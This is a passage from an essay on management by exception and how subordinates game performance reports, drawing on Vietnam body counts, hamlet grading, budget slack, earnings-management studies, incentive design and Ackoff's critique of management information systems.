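The evidence that plants deceived headquarters is weaker. In *The Reckoning* (1986), the journalist David Halberstam describes managers who were ordered to use up the parts for an old model before starting on a new one. They threw the leftover parts into a river and reported that they had carried out the order. Unlike the memos and minutes about the engines, this is an anecdote, and it doesn't show how common such tricks were. If it is true, a stock count would not have exposed the managers, because the parts were gone.

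### Planning, programming and budgeting

McNamara became secretary of defense in 1961. Until then, the Army, Navy and Air Force had largely drawn up their own budgets, one year at a time. His comptroller, Charles Hitch, introduced the planning, programming and budgeting system, which grouped spending by purpose. Planners considered what forces the country might need. Programmers turned these conclusions into a list of forces and costs for several years ahead, and the department requested the next year's money in its budget.

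The Air Force's bombers and the Navy's missile submarines, for example, now appeared in the same programme for nuclear forces. McNamara could ask which would destroy a given set of targets more cheaply, and analysts under the economist Alain Enthoven made such comparisons for him. Once he had approved a programme, he managed changes to it by exception, requiring the services to get his permission only for those above set limits.

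The Pentagon was still using a version of the system half a century after McNamara left in 1968. This suggests it met a need, though large organisations also keep procedures out of habit. The system was mainly a method for choosing future forces. A commander's report on last month's fighting raised a different problem, because often nobody in Washington could check it.

### Counting the enemy dead

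Vietnam had no clear front lines, so commanders could not measure progress by the territory they captured, as they had in the Second World War. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009) describes the goals that McNamara and the secretary of state gave General William Westmoreland, the American commander, in February 1966. His forces were to wear down enemy troops as fast as the other side could replace them and increase the share of South Vietnam's population living in secure areas.

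For the first goal, American units reported a body count, the number of enemy dead. Officers were judged by the counts they supplied. According to *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V* (Askonas, 2017), they usually held field commands for only six or twelve months. That was too short to show results from winning support for the South Vietnamese government, but long enough to produce a high body count. Some officers counted the same dead twice or sent their men on unnecessary missions. They could also count dead civilians as soldiers.

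*Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013) recounts an exchange that Kinnard, who served two tours in Vietnam, remembered overhearing between a general and a colonel. The general questioned the colonel about his body count. When the colonel said that the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas, were getting harder to find, the general replied, "Well, brigade commanders aren't."

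Comparing a count with a second figure could sometimes show that the count needed checking. Operation Speedy Express began in late 1968, after McNamara had left office. The 9th Infantry Division reported killing 10,899 Viet Cong in the operation but captured only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 dead. Such a large gap suggests that many of the dead were unarmed or that the count was inflated, although survivors may have carried some weapons away. The division's commander, Julian Ewell, was promoted, even though officials responsible for winning over the population were furious at the operation.

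McNamara's analysts distrusted the figures. In *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), Enthoven and his former colleague Wayne Smith wrote that officers faced no penalty for overstating enemy losses, while reporting low ones could lead to sharp questions about American casualties.

### Kinnard's survey of generals

In 1974 Kinnard, by then a retired brigadier general and a professor of political science, sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972. Kinnard promised the generals anonymity. Frank Jones of the US Army War College reports that 64% of them, about 111, completed it.

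Of those who replied, 61% said that body counts were "often inflated", and 55% called the kill ratio, which compares enemy deaths with friendly ones, a misleading way to estimate progress. History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* quotes one general as saying that many commanders filed false reports "to prevent their own relief" from command.

The survey is strong evidence that inflation was widespread, since the generals had commanded the units or received their reports. Even if every general who did not reply would have disagreed, 39% of the whole group said the counts were often inflated. But Kinnard asked how often counts were inflated, not by how much. He later told the *Washington Post* that 61% had called the count "grossly exaggerated", a stronger claim than the one the generals had endorsed.

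Askonas thinks the overall error was fairly small, no more than 15% or 20%, judging by what is now known of North Vietnamese losses. He argues that small infantry patrols inflated their counts the most, but that more of the reported deaths came from artillery and bombing, where he considers the estimates more cautious. His figure is compatible with the survey, because many units could have inflated their counts without doubling the total.

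An error of that size could still matter. Suppose the enemy can replace 10,000 soldiers a month and the Americans report killing 11,000. If the count is 20% too high, the true number is about 9,200 and the enemy force is growing. The force is also growing if the count is accurate but the enemy can replace 12,000 a month. Askonas argues that American commanders erred more in judging what the enemy could sustain than in counting its dead. They underestimated the losses the enemy would accept and how far it could limit them by avoiding battle.

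### How advisers graded hamlets

To measure progress towards the second goal, McNamara asked the Central Intelligence Agency in October 1966 for a computer-based system covering every hamlet in South Vietnam. According to Belcher's *Sensing, Territory, Population*, a small team designed the Hamlet Evaluation System in two weeks. It came into use in January 1967 and ran until 1973.

Each month the American adviser in each of more than 200 districts filled in a worksheet for every hamlet there. He graded 18 indicators from A, the best, to E. The indicators were grouped into six categories, which covered enemy military activity, enemy political activity, the hamlet's defences, local government, health and education, and the economy. An E for economic programmes meant that none had started, and an A meant that most were well advanced. The worksheets went through the province to Saigon, where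 clerks transferred them to punch cards, one for each of about 11,300 hamlets. A computer averaged the 18 grades into one.

An average grade could hide as much as a total cost could. If A counts as 5 and E as 1, a hamlet with a D on all nine security indicators and a B on the other nine averages 3, or a C. A hamlet with the grades reversed also averages a C, although only the first is in immediate danger. An officer reading the overall grades would have had to go back to the worksheets to tell the two apart.

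### What the reviewers found

The Army hired the Simulmatics Corporation, a research firm, to test the system in 1967. Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968), in *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, interviewed advisers in 40 districts. In 28 of these, Vietnamese interviewers also questioned 543 residents and 66 officials from 106 hamlets. The researchers turned the answers into grades and compared them with the advisers' grades. In the table, 1 means a perfect correlation and 0 means no correlation.

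| Advisers' grades compared with | Overall | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents' answers | 0.07 | – | – |
| Hamlet chiefs' answers | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| The researchers' own grades | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

Pool and colleagues called the system "basically sound" for following trends across the country and within districts, but not for judging single indicators in a hamlet. Their case is reasonable for security but weak for the other indicators. Advisers' and residents' ratings were within one letter grade in 69% of hamlets, but chance would have produced 67%. The sample also left out the most dangerous hamlets because interviewers could not safely go there.

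A low correlation does not prove that the advisers were wrong, because residents had their own reasons to give misleading answers. Congressman John Tunney, who criticised the system in a December 1968 report and called it "garbage in, garbage out", pointed out that villagers could risk their lives by talking to a foreign soldier about security. He also thought that advisers' twelve-month tours were too short.

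Many advisers graded hamlets they had not seen. Only 16 of the 39 advisers for whom Pool and colleagues had figures visited at least 80% of their hamlets, although Belcher writes that advisers visited every hamlet each month. In the districts that advisers considered least secure, seven out of 11 visited fewer than 60%, so they depended most on other people's reports where trouble was most likely. Three quarters of all the advisers relied partly on the district chief, a South Vietnamese official with an interest in good grades, and more than half had no training in Vietnamese.

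Pool and colleagues found no evidence that the advisers deliberately inflated their grades. Only one of the 40 said that his superior's likely reaction affected his grades, and officers at province level denied judging advisers by the grades. People might deny such things even in anonymous interviews, but grades also didn't rise steadily over an adviser's tour, as they might have if he were trying to show progress. The advisers were nevertheless optimistic. Their average grades were more than one letter above the researchers' in seven districts and more than one letter below in only one.

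The researchers saw that more emphasis on the reports from senior officers could make matters worse, because advisers might take it as a demand for progress. They recommended judging advisers on candour and accuracy instead, and letting them change a grade without justifying it.

Later versions of the system, introduced in 1969 and 1971, moved the final grading from advisers to headquarters. This could make the grading more consistent, but headquarters still depended on what the advisers reported. Hunt, in *New Directions*, writes that the Nixon White House found the results vague and ambiguous. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, a much later study, nevertheless used the data to examine how violence against civilians varied with each side's control of territory.

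### Were the figures to blame?

Some historians think critics have made too much of the measurements. Daddis disputes the common view that the Army simply used body counts to judge its progress. Askonas notes that Westmoreland's headquarters collected more than 180 measures, and argues that nobody could tell which mattered without a clearer strategy. The generals Kinnard surveyed give this argument some support, since 68% said the war's objectives had been less clear than they might have been or had needed rethinking.

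In December 1965, President Johnson asked McNamara whether there was "no sure victory" whatever they did militarily. McNamara agreed and said, "We have been too optimistic." He was not simply deceived by good news, and more honest reporting of body counts would not have settled what to do about the lack of a sure military victory.

False reporting explains much of what went wrong with body counts in the field. Officers inflated the counts because their careers depended on them, and more independent checks or a different basis for promotion could have helped. Cases where subordinates left out bad news altogether are harder to trace in these records.

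The worst failure of the hamlet figures could occur even when everyone reported honestly. At a press conference in December 1967, a journalist pointed out that the population counted as secure had grown by 500,000 during the year, and that about as many villagers had been displaced into refugee camps. Robert Komer, who ran the programme to win over the countryside, did not deny the connection and replied that people who moved into secure areas did improve the security figures. An attack that drove villagers from their homes into a guarded camp could therefore be counted as progress.

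George Allen, who had helped design the system, said in 1985 that about 2,000 of the original 13,000 hamlets had disappeared, largely because American military operations, especially bombing, had forced people to leave. Removing any of those hamlets that had been graded D from the list would have raised the average grade of the rest.

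## Budget slack and the gaming of thresholds

Officers in Vietnam improved their reports by inflating the count of enemy dead. A manager with a budget may not need to falsify anything, because he helps set the standard and decides when to spend much of the money.

The head of a depot who expects to spend $100,000 a month might persuade head office that he needs $112,000. If head office questions only overspending above a threshold of $10,000, he can spend $122,000 before anyone contacts him. The extra $12,000 is budgetary slack, which a subordinate builds into a budget by asking for more than he needs or promising less than he can deliver.

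Managers have reason to build slack into a budget if missing it brings trouble and beating it brings little credit. Brownell (1982), in *The Motivational Impact of Management-by-Exception in a Budgetary Context*, surveyed middle managers at two electronics companies and a steel company. According to the 122 who gave usable answers, unfavourable variances received more attention than favourable ones about 81% of the time. Senior managers chose whom to survey, so the sample was not random. Still, the practice these managers described is far from Taylor's, in which an assistant was supposed to mark the especially good results as well as the bad ones.

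### Moving results across the line

A manager can also manipulate whether he meets the budget after it is fixed. *Paying People to Lie* (Jensen, 2003) describes a heavy-equipment maker whose managers shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands to record the sales in the quarter they needed. They then finished the machines in a warehouse near the customer, at great expense. This allowed the managers to meet their budget and earn their bonuses, but it reduced the company's profit.

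A depot head can move costs just as easily, by delaying a repair bill or charging it to an account with room to spare, as Emerson's railroad workers did with their idle hours.

The direction of the gaming depends on where the manager expects to finish. Jensen describes a common bonus plan in which a manager gets no bonus below 80% of the target, a substantial one at 80%, and more for each further gain up to a limit at 120%.

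| Expected result | What the manager gains by doing |
|---|---|
| Just below 80% of target | Bringing profit forward from next year, to reach the bonus |
| Far below 80% | Pushing profit into next year, since this year's bonus is lost anyway |
| Above 120% | Pushing profit into next year, since more profit earns nothing now |

Jensen watched the top managers of one manufacturer apparently try to shift profit into the current year, and then into the next one, in a single autumn. In September they announced a 10% price rise from 2 January, which gave customers a reason to order before the year ended. By November they could see they would miss their bonuses anyway, and they announced the largest quarterly loss in the company's history. A superior who investigates such a loss will probably see profits recover the following year and may credit his own intervention.

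If head office bases next year's budget on this year's spending, managers have a reason to spend any money they have left over. A depot that spends $94,000 of its $100,000 monthly budget will get only $94,000 a month next year, so its head may find something to buy with the other $6,000. The depot's spending then matches the standard exactly, and nobody asks about it.

Good results can be unwelcome for the same reason. In 2001 the American supermarket company Kroger restated its accounts because executives at Ralphs, one of its chains, had left some income unreported. When a quarter's results beat the budget, they recorded the extra money in other accounts instead. Economists call the practice of basing the next target on the latest performance the ratchet principle, because the target easily goes up and seldom comes down.

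Factory workers understood the ratchet too. Donald Roy worked in a machine shop for almost a year and secretly recorded his own and his colleagues' output under a piece-rate scheme. In 1952 he estimated that productivity would rise by 33% to 150% if the men stopped deliberately holding back. Jensen thinks solving such problems elsewhere could produce gains of 50% to 100%, but one machine shop is weak evidence for that, and he admits no good estimate of the total cost exists.

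### How much slack is there?

Chris Argyris published an early study of budgets and factory supervisors in 1952. He found that budget staff saw their job as finding weaknesses in the factory and reporting them upwards, so each success for them was a failure for a supervisor. Brownell notes that Argyris may have been the first to observe that budgets failed more often because of how managers used them than because of their technical design.

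In 1968 Michael Schiff and Arie Lewin estimated that slack could make up 20% to 25% of the operating expenses in a division's budget. In their 1970 article *The impact of people on budgets*, they argued that managers can best achieve their personal goals with a slack budget, and so are likely to use their influence over the budget to get one. In a 1973 study by Mohamed Onsi, 80% of middle managers said they bargained for slack, and top managers said they had at least a rough idea how much there was.

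If the people at the top know about the slack, it is partly an arrangement that suits both sides, because easy budgets give a superior fewer missed targets to investigate. Merchant and Manzoni, in *The achievability of budget targets in profit centers*, studied 54 profit centres in 12 corporations and found that managers could expect to meet most targets eight or nine years out of ten. Most textbooks recommended targets that managers would meet less than half the time. With targets like those in the study, about three of the delivery firm's twenty depots would miss their budget in a typical year. With the textbook targets, at least ten would, and a manager who had to question them all would no longer be managing by exception.

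Slack can also be useful. A depot head with $12,000 to spare can repair a van without asking anyone. A PRINCE2 tolerance gives him the same freedom, but his superior knows how large it is. Because slack is hidden, if a depot that needs $100,000 spends $108,000 against a padded budget of $112,000, the superior sees a saving of $4,000, although the depot may have wasted $8,000.

In a 1985 laboratory experiment, S. Mark Young let participants help set their own production budgets. They built in slack, and the more risk-averse participants built in more. Participants felt more social pressure not to misrepresent their abilities when management knew what those abilities were. This supports Taylor's view that time study would make workers' estimates more honest, though a supervisor in a real firm has far more to lose than a laboratory volunteer.

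### Does pressure to meet the budget make it worse?

In 1972 Anthony Hopwood compared how superiors in an American manufacturing company judged the heads of cost centres, units responsible for their costs but not for sales. Some superiors judged them mainly by whether they met the budget, while others treated the budget as one piece of evidence about longer-term performance. Heads judged in the first, "budget-constrained" style reported more tension and worse relations with their colleagues and superiors, and they manipulated the accounts more.

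David Otley studied a British company six years later and got results that contradicted Hopwood's, possibly because Otley's managers ran fairly independent units, whereas Hopwood's cost centres depended on one another. A budget measures a manager's performance more fairly when other people's delays do not affect his figures.

Brownell found a correlation of −0.09 between motivation and superiors' preoccupation with unfavourable variances, too small to distinguish from zero in his sample. This is compatible with Hopwood's finding about manipulation, since a manager can work hard to meet a budget he has padded.

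### The missing small losses

Surveys depend on what managers are willing to admit. Published accounts offer another kind of evidence, because zero profit is a threshold that investors and lenders watch closely. If managers did not care about it, one would expect roughly as many firms to report a tiny loss as a tiny profit. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, found unusually few small losses and unusually many small profits. They also found unusually few small decreases from the previous year's earnings and unusually many small increases.

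Durtschi and Easton (2005), in *Earnings Management?*, objected that the researchers' own methods could produce the gap. Studies usually divide profit by a firm's market value so that they can compare large firms with small ones. But investors value loss-making firms differently from profitable ones. Suppose one firm earns $1 million and investors value it at $20 million, while another loses $1 million and investors value it at $5 million. The profit becomes 5% and the loss becomes −20%, four times as far from zero, although neither firm has manipulated its earnings. Durtschi and Easton also argued that some studies selected samples that left out more firms on one side of zero than on the other.

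Burgstahler and Chuk (2015) replied in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?* that Durtschi and Easton had shown how to make the gap disappear, but not that dividing by market value creates it. In a chart of undivided profits, Durtschi and Easton had used intervals of the same width for every firm. In Burgstahler and Chuk's data, the typical firm in the smallest quarter was worth $7.5 million and the typical firm in the largest was worth almost $2 billion, so a profit of $1 million is 13% of the small firm's value and 0.05% of the large one's. If the intervals are too wide for a firm, the one just below zero fills up with losses too big to hide, and the few missing small losses are no longer visible.

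Burgstahler and Chuk matched the width of the intervals to the size of the firms and left the profits undivided. The gap was then statistically significant in the three largest quarters of firms, but the evidence was inconclusive for the smallest. They also cite a 2013 study by Gilliam and colleagues, which found that the gap at zero disappeared after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an American law that tightened the rules on company accounts. Neither researchers' methods nor the way investors value losses had changed in a way that would explain this, so the disappearance is hard to reconcile with Durtschi and Easton's explanation. One would expect it if managers had become more afraid of being caught.

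How firms avoided small losses is less clear. Dechow, Richardson and Tuna (2003), in *Why Are Earnings Kinky?*, could not confirm that they used accruals, the accounting adjustments that change profit without moving cash. Roychowdhury, in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, found signs that firms with small profits had changed their operations instead. An auditor may find nothing wrong when a firm cuts its prices in December to sell more goods. Van der Stede (2015), in *Evidence suggests that firms set targets to avoid small losses*, adds the more innocent possibility that some firms plan from the start to finish just above zero.

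The delivery firm's manager could use the same method on his depots. Suppose 15 of the year's 240 monthly results fall between $8,000 and $10,000 over budget, and only two fall between $10,000 and $12,000. Such a sharp drop at the $10,000 threshold would suggest that depot heads are holding back bills. He would need the complete figures to notice it, because an exception report leaves out the 15 results below the threshold.

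### Paying without jumps

Jensen blames the way firms pay managers for meeting budgets, and would keep the budgets themselves. He cites a scheme Chrysler introduced for its dealers in January 2001. Dealers who sold no more than 75% of their monthly target got no bonus. Above that they got $150 for each vehicle, rising to $250 at 100% of the target and $500 above 110%. A dealer with a target of 100 vehicles would earn $27,250 by selling 109 and $55,500 by selling 111. In April, dealers who saw they would miss their targets cut their orders, and Chrysler's sales fell by 18% while the industry's fell by 10%. Jensen suspects that dealers also delayed sales until May, when they would have a better chance of reaching the top rate.

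Under his remedy, pay rises in a straight line with performance and does not depend on the target. A manager who receives 2% of his division's profit earns $20,000 on a profit of $1 million, whether the budget was $800,000 or $1.2 million. He gains nothing by arguing for a lower budget, and almost nothing by moving profit from one year to another. The firm can then use the budget for planning. Accurate figures matter because other people act on them. At a beverage company, a regional sales manager underestimated demand so that he could easily beat his forecast. The operations staff believed him, and the whole region ran out of the company's main product during a holiday season.

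Supporters of demanding goals object that such goals make people work harder. Edwin Locke, a psychologist who studied goal-setting, counted more than 500 studies, about 90% of them with positive results. One survey of real organisations found an average improvement of 16%. Jensen replies that these studies rarely measured the harm done by gaming. He guesses that the harm usually exceeds the benefit, but concedes that nobody had good statistics on this.

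A laboratory study by Maurice Schweitzer and colleagues, which Jensen cites, suggests that changing pay solves only part of the problem. Participants told only to do their best lied about their results 14.8% of the time. Among those who narrowly missed a goal, the rate was 34.8% when there was no payment for reaching it and 48% when there was. More than half of the increase from 14.8% to 48% therefore came from the goal itself.

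Exception reports create a serious difficulty for management by exception because a manager's treatment changes abruptly at the reporting threshold. If the threshold is $10,000 over budget, a depot head who is $10,100 over gets a telephone call that he would not have got at $9,900. Jensen says that pay, promotions and other rewards must not depend on the target. But a head who dreads the call will still hold back a bill to avoid it, even if his pay changes in a straight line with his results.

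The ratchet can also return. Suppose a manager finds a way to raise performance by 10%, but has to work harder every year to keep it there. If the firm uses this year's result to reset the line, he is rewarded for the extra work only in the first year. Jensen recommends fixing the lines several years ahead, although he sees no perfect way to allow for changes in the market. A dishonest manager can also still gain by inventing results, because higher results bring higher pay.

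### Paying for an accurate forecast

Straight-line pay removes a reason to lie about next year, but it doesn't reward careful forecasting. A planned economy needs accurate forecasts because one factory's output is another's raw material. In 1971 the Soviet Union began to introduce a bonus that depended on both the forecast and the result. Weitzman (1976) analysed this bonus in *The new Soviet incentive model*.

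Suppose a manager receives 0.4 for each unit he forecasts. He gets another 0.2 for each unit he produces above the forecast and loses 0.6 for each unit below it. If he can produce 100 and forecasts 100, he earns 40. If he forecasts 80, he earns 32 plus 4 for the extra 20 units, or 36. If he forecasts 120, he earns 48 minus 12, which is also 36.

| Actual output | Bonus if he forecasts 80 | Bonus if he forecasts 100 | Bonus if he forecasts 120 |
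|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 32 | 28 | 24 |
| 100 | 36 | 40 | 36 |
| 120 | 40 | 44 | 48 |

In every row the manager earns the most when his forecast is accurate, and in every column he earns more by producing more. This holds for any rates, as long as the reward for each unit forecast is higher than the reward for each unit above the forecast and lower than the penalty for each unit below it.

A real manager does not know exactly what he will produce. If he raises his forecast by one unit and then reaches it, he gains 0.4 but gives up the 0.2 he would have earned for exceeding the lower forecast, a net gain of 0.2. If he falls short, he gains 0.4 and loses 0.6, a net loss of 0.2. He should therefore keep raising the forecast until he is as likely to miss it as to reach it. In general, with a reward of b for each unit forecast, a for each unit above and c for each unit below, his best forecast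 satisfies

probability of reaching the forecast = (c − b) ÷ (c − a)

Raising the penalty from 0.6 to 0.8 raises this probability from a half to two thirds, so the manager will forecast more cautiously. Planners might want that for steel, where a shortage would stop other factories. Weitzman saw no evidence that Soviet planners had seriously analysed how to set the rates. He also showed that a manager who dislikes risk will forecast less than the formula implies, and planners who do not know how cautious he is cannot fully correct for it.

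The scheme rewards honest forecasts but can encourage managers to misreport their results. Suppose a manager forecasts 100 in each of two years and produces 90 and then 110. He earns 34 and 42, or 76 in total. If he can move ten units from the second year's accounts to the first, he will report 100 both times and earn 80. Jensen's objection to bends in the pay line applies here too, because the pay rate changes at the manager's forecast.

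The scheme also fails if this year's result sets next year's standard. Soviet planners first gave each enterprise a provisional target and a bonus for meeting it, then added or subtracted the 0.4 for each unit by which the enterprise raised or lowered that target. Suppose the provisional target is 100 and the bonus is 40. A manager who forecasts and produces 101 earns 40.4. If the planners then raise next year's provisional target to 101 and keep the bonus at 40, he will earn only 39.6 when he goes back to forecasting and producing 100. Over the two years, he earns no more than if he had produced 100 in both.

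Weitzman left this problem out of his calculations to keep them simple. He thought it would be less acute than before, because planners were supposed to fix the targets and rates for five years at a time. *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (Snowberger, 1977), a comment on the article, began to analyse what happens over two periods when planners adjust targets to past performance. Economists have since blamed the scheme's failure in practice on the ratchet, which planners could have avoided only by keeping a promise to ignore what they had just learned about a factory.

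### Who benefits from a flawed report?

Both remedies assume that senior managers want accurate figures. Armstrong's *Variance Reporting and the Delegation of Blame* (1989) questioned this. Researchers had long criticised the effects of variance reports on motivation but had not explained why firms kept using them. Drawing on a case study of a simple labour cost reporting system, Armstrong suggested that firms kept them partly because they let senior managers pass the blame for the organisation's problems down to others. He argued that the features that make this easy are in some respects the exact opposite of those that would motivate people.

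We can't tell from a single case how often this happens, and firms may also keep bad reports out of habit or because nobody has designed a better one. But the argument would explain why a known fault can last for decades. Ficker's method did not charge a foreman for idle machines. A report that does is unfair to him, but it spares his superiors from explaining the lack of orders.

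## Computer exception reports and Ackoff's critique

Emerson's clerk soon lost interest in comparing thousands of repair costs with earlier ones, but a machine could make such comparisons every day. *An Introduction to IBM Punched Card Data Processing*, an IBM training manual, presented punched cards as a way to manage "by exception". In stock control, for example, the manager would hear only about items with too much or too little stock. A paper from UNIDO, the United Nations' industrial development organisation, describes a computer doing the same for a company's whole plan. Staff loaded the actual figures for production, sales and costs, and the computer calculated how far each differed from the plan, allowing for a tolerance zone.

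Taylor had described the exception principle in one paragraph. In 1964 Lester Bittel published a 320-page book on it, *Management by Exception*, which he presented in the subtitle as a way to systematise and simplify the manager's job.

### Who promoted management information systems

A more ambitious idea was the management information system (MIS), a single computer system that would inform every manager in a firm. The historian Thomas Haigh (2001) traces its public debut to a small American Management Association conference in 1959, where the consultant Charles Stein described a system that would meet all the information needs of all levels of management. It would include mathematical models that calculated how any department's decision affected the whole firm's goals.

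Haigh attributes much of the idea's appeal to the ambitions of the "systems men", corporate specialists in forms, office machines and clerical procedures. They wanted to advise top executives, but most worked deep in the accounting department. A system that needed data from every department gave them a reason to work across the whole firm and escape the accountants' control. They argued that accountants only reported the past, while a computer could make forecasts and pick out what mattered from a mass of routine data. They often called this management by exception.

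A 1963 study by the consultants McKinsey found that two thirds of large companies were not saving money with their computers. Better management was a convenient alternative selling point for computer manufacturers because nobody could measure it. One textbook approvingly quoted a General Electric manager as saying that a system justified by cost savings was not a management information system.

Haigh found no record of any major company completing a fully integrated MIS in the 1960s or 1970s. In a 1966 survey, all 33 manufacturers were working on objectives for a "total" system, but none had made connecting its existing programs an immediate goal. Companies tended to add long statistical printouts to those programs and call the result an MIS. In 1970 William Zani of Harvard complained that such systems cluttered managers' desks with probably irrelevant printouts.

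### Ackoff's five assumptions

In *Management Misinformation Systems* (1967), Russell Ackoff, who worked in operations research (the application of mathematical models to management problems), blamed such failures on five assumptions that designers made. He thought these assumptions were wrong in many cases, if not most.

| Designers assumed that | Ackoff's objection |
|---|---|
| Managers mainly lack relevant information | They suffer more from an excess of irrelevant information |
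| Managers need the information they ask for | They cannot know what they need without a good model of the decision |
| Managers who have the right information will decide well | Many problems are too complex for unaided judgement |
| More communication between managers improves results | It can do harm when their targets conflict |
| Managers need to know only how to use the system | They must be able to evaluate it |

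Ackoff had seen a daily stock report of about 600 pages that circulated among managers. He thought an information system should mainly filter and condense, and he had tried to measure how far a text could be condensed without losing its value to readers. Experts chose four good articles on operations research and four poor ones. Writers then cut each article to two thirds and one third of its length and wrote a short abstract. Students who read the one-third version of a good article did as well in an examination as those who read the full text, but those who read only the abstract did worse. For the poor articles, students who read only the abstract did best. Only two students read each version of each article, so Ackoff drew no general conclusion.

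Ackoff's evidence on what managers ask for came from an oil company. Its marketing managers named almost seventy variables that they thought affected a service station's sales. Researchers added about half as many again, found about 35 statistically significant and built a forecast from them. An operations research team then made better predictions from traffic flow alone, and later explained sales by how much time drivers thought they would lose by stopping. An exception report based on the first forecast could have alerted managers to unusual values of about 35 variables when one would have been more useful.

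Ackoff's example of harmful communication was a department store. The store judged its merchandising manager by gross sales, so he asked for enough stock to meet the most optimistic forecast. The purchasing manager, who was judged by how quickly stock sold, had the same forecasts, knew the request was too high, and planned to buy only the amount expected to sell. When the merchandising manager found out, he adjusted his price, and the purchasing manager reduced the order again. Ackoff writes that the store would eventually have bought and sold nothing if it had not stopped the two departments from communicating. He admits the example is a caricature, but the incentives resemble those of a depot head who pads a budget and a head office that cuts it because it expects padding.

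### The stock-control case

Ackoff illustrated the fifth assumption with a case from his own consulting. A division of a medium-sized company had installed a computerised stock-control system about a year earlier, with equipment costing about $2 million. It now wanted to replace the equipment at several times the price. The company's chairman had received a long justification for the request but did not feel competent to judge it, so he asked Ackoff for help.

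The division gave Ackoff a long briefing on the system, which was large but fairly simple. Each part had a maximum stock level and a reorder point, the lower level at which the computer should order more. The computer tracked stock, placed the orders and printed many reports on the stock and on its own actions.

Ackoff asked whether many parts had been above their new maximum when the division installed the system. Many had, so he asked for a list of about thirty of them. He and the system's designer used old daily reports to plot the stock of the first part on the list. The computer had reordered it as soon as the stock came down to the maximum. The designer said that Ackoff had found one of the system's few errors by sheer luck. As they continued plotting, they saw that the computer had kept reordering too early, so the stock had never fallen much below the maximum. The program was using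 the maximum stock level as the reorder point for more than half the parts on the list.

Ackoff next asked about parts that the division used only in pairs, such as nuts and bolts. The numbers withdrawn should have been equal, but for more than half the pairs, the previous day's records showed very large differences that nobody could explain.

By the end of the day, rough calculations showed that the system was costing almost $150,000 a month more than the manual one it had replaced, mostly because of excess stock. At that rate, it would lose about $1.8 million a year, nearly the price of the equipment. Ackoff recommended redesigning the system as quickly as possible and holding off on buying the new equipment.

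An ordinary exception report could easily have missed the fault. Suppose a part has a maximum stock of 1,000 and a reorder point of 200, the factory uses it at a steady rate, and deliveries arrive at once. A correct program lets the stock fall from 1,000 to 200 before refilling it, so the average is 600. The faulty program refills it as soon as it drops below 1,000, so the average is almost 1,000, about two thirds higher. A report that listed only parts below 200 or above 1,000 would be empty in both cases, and a manager might even have thought the faulty system was working well because parts never ran out.

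Ackoff's questions required no knowledge of computers. He thought the managers could have asked them but felt incompetent to. He also thought they would never have let a manual system get so far out of control. His story shows that detailed reports are little protection if nobody feels able to question them, but it is a consultant's account of an unnamed company and cannot show how common such faults were.

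### More filtering, with a way to check it

Ackoff still supported exception reports despite this case. He wrote that an information system should report deviations from expectations even when nobody had asked about them, and that this required "an extensive exception-reporting system". But he wanted designers to first work out which decisions the firm ought to make. One company decided whether to make or buy a part only when it first stocked the part, and had not reviewed some of these decisions for up to twenty years. No exception report would have flagged them, because the firm had no expectation to compare them with.

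The designers would then model each important decision, where they could, to find out what information it required. They would also assume that the finished system had serious faults and plan how to detect and correct them.

Ackoff described a partly working system of this kind at a company that divided its market into about 200 areas. Each month the marketing manager and his staff entered their proposed policies for each area into a computer model, which forecast the results, and they changed the policies until the forecast satisfied them. At the end of the month, the computer compared the actual results with the forecast. If an area's results differed by more than chance would explain, the operations research group looked for the reason. If the cause was permanent, the group changed the model.

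A deviation could therefore lead the company to correct its expectations as well as its sales methods. Argyris (1982) drew a similar distinction in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*. A thermostat corrects the temperature of a room, which he called single-loop learning, while double-loop learning also questions the thermostat's setting. The stock-control program carried out single-loop learning very reliably, but its setting was wrong.

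Haigh cites Ackoff for the view that executives could not properly understand information and should rely on experts. Ackoff's article partly supports this, since he wanted specialists to build models and give managers decision rules for problems too complex for them. But he also insisted that no firm should install an MIS unless it had trained the managers to "evaluate and hence control it rather than be controlled by it".

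Curtis Jones of Harvard objected to the filtering itself in 1970. He warned that models could lock in and hide their builders' assumptions, and wanted staff to give executives more alternatives to consider. Ackoff's monthly comparison could expose a bad assumption if it led to wrong forecasts, but it would be less likely to reveal a good policy that nobody had thought to put into the model.

### Which problems can a computer find?

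John Dearden, an expert on financial controls, had criticised MIS since 1964 and summarised his case in a 1972 article, *MIS Is a Mirage*. According to Haigh, Dearden argued that no general set of principles linked the different kinds of information managers used. He accepted that systems specialists had succeeded in logistics, where they tied together production, distribution and ordering, but he ridiculed the idea that the same methods would work in finance or marketing. He thought a company with poor financial controls should hire better managers, and that a computer could at most make the paperwork cheaper.

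Ackoff's case complicates this argument because the system that failed handled logistics. Better managers might have questioned it, but the managers in this case had apparently kept the manual system under control and did not think they were qualified to judge a computer.

Gorry and Scott Morton (1971), in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, divided problems by how they are solved instead of by department. A problem is fully structured if someone can write rules for finding it, working out possible solutions and choosing between them. Their example was reordering stock when demand, delivery times and costs are well known. When the stock reaches the reorder point, a formula gives the quantity and the computer places the order. They called a problem unstructured if people had to use judgement at all three stages, and semi-structured if people needed it at one or two. They combined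 this with three levels of management activity.

| Activity | Largely structured | Largely unstructured |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling specific tasks | Reordering stock, processing customers' orders | Scheduling jobs in a machine shop |
| Controlling the use of resources | Analysing variances in engineered costs, short-term forecasting | Preparing budgets |
| Strategic planning | Choosing a factory's location | Buying another company, planning new products |

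In management by exception, the computer finds the problem and the manager solves it, so the computer needs a reliable rule for finding problems. Gorry and Scott Morton pointed out that some problems are hard to find but fairly easy to solve. The delivery firm's worn brakes are an example, since any garage could replace them. For such problems, they suggested that the manager search with a computer's help, asking questions and looking through the data.

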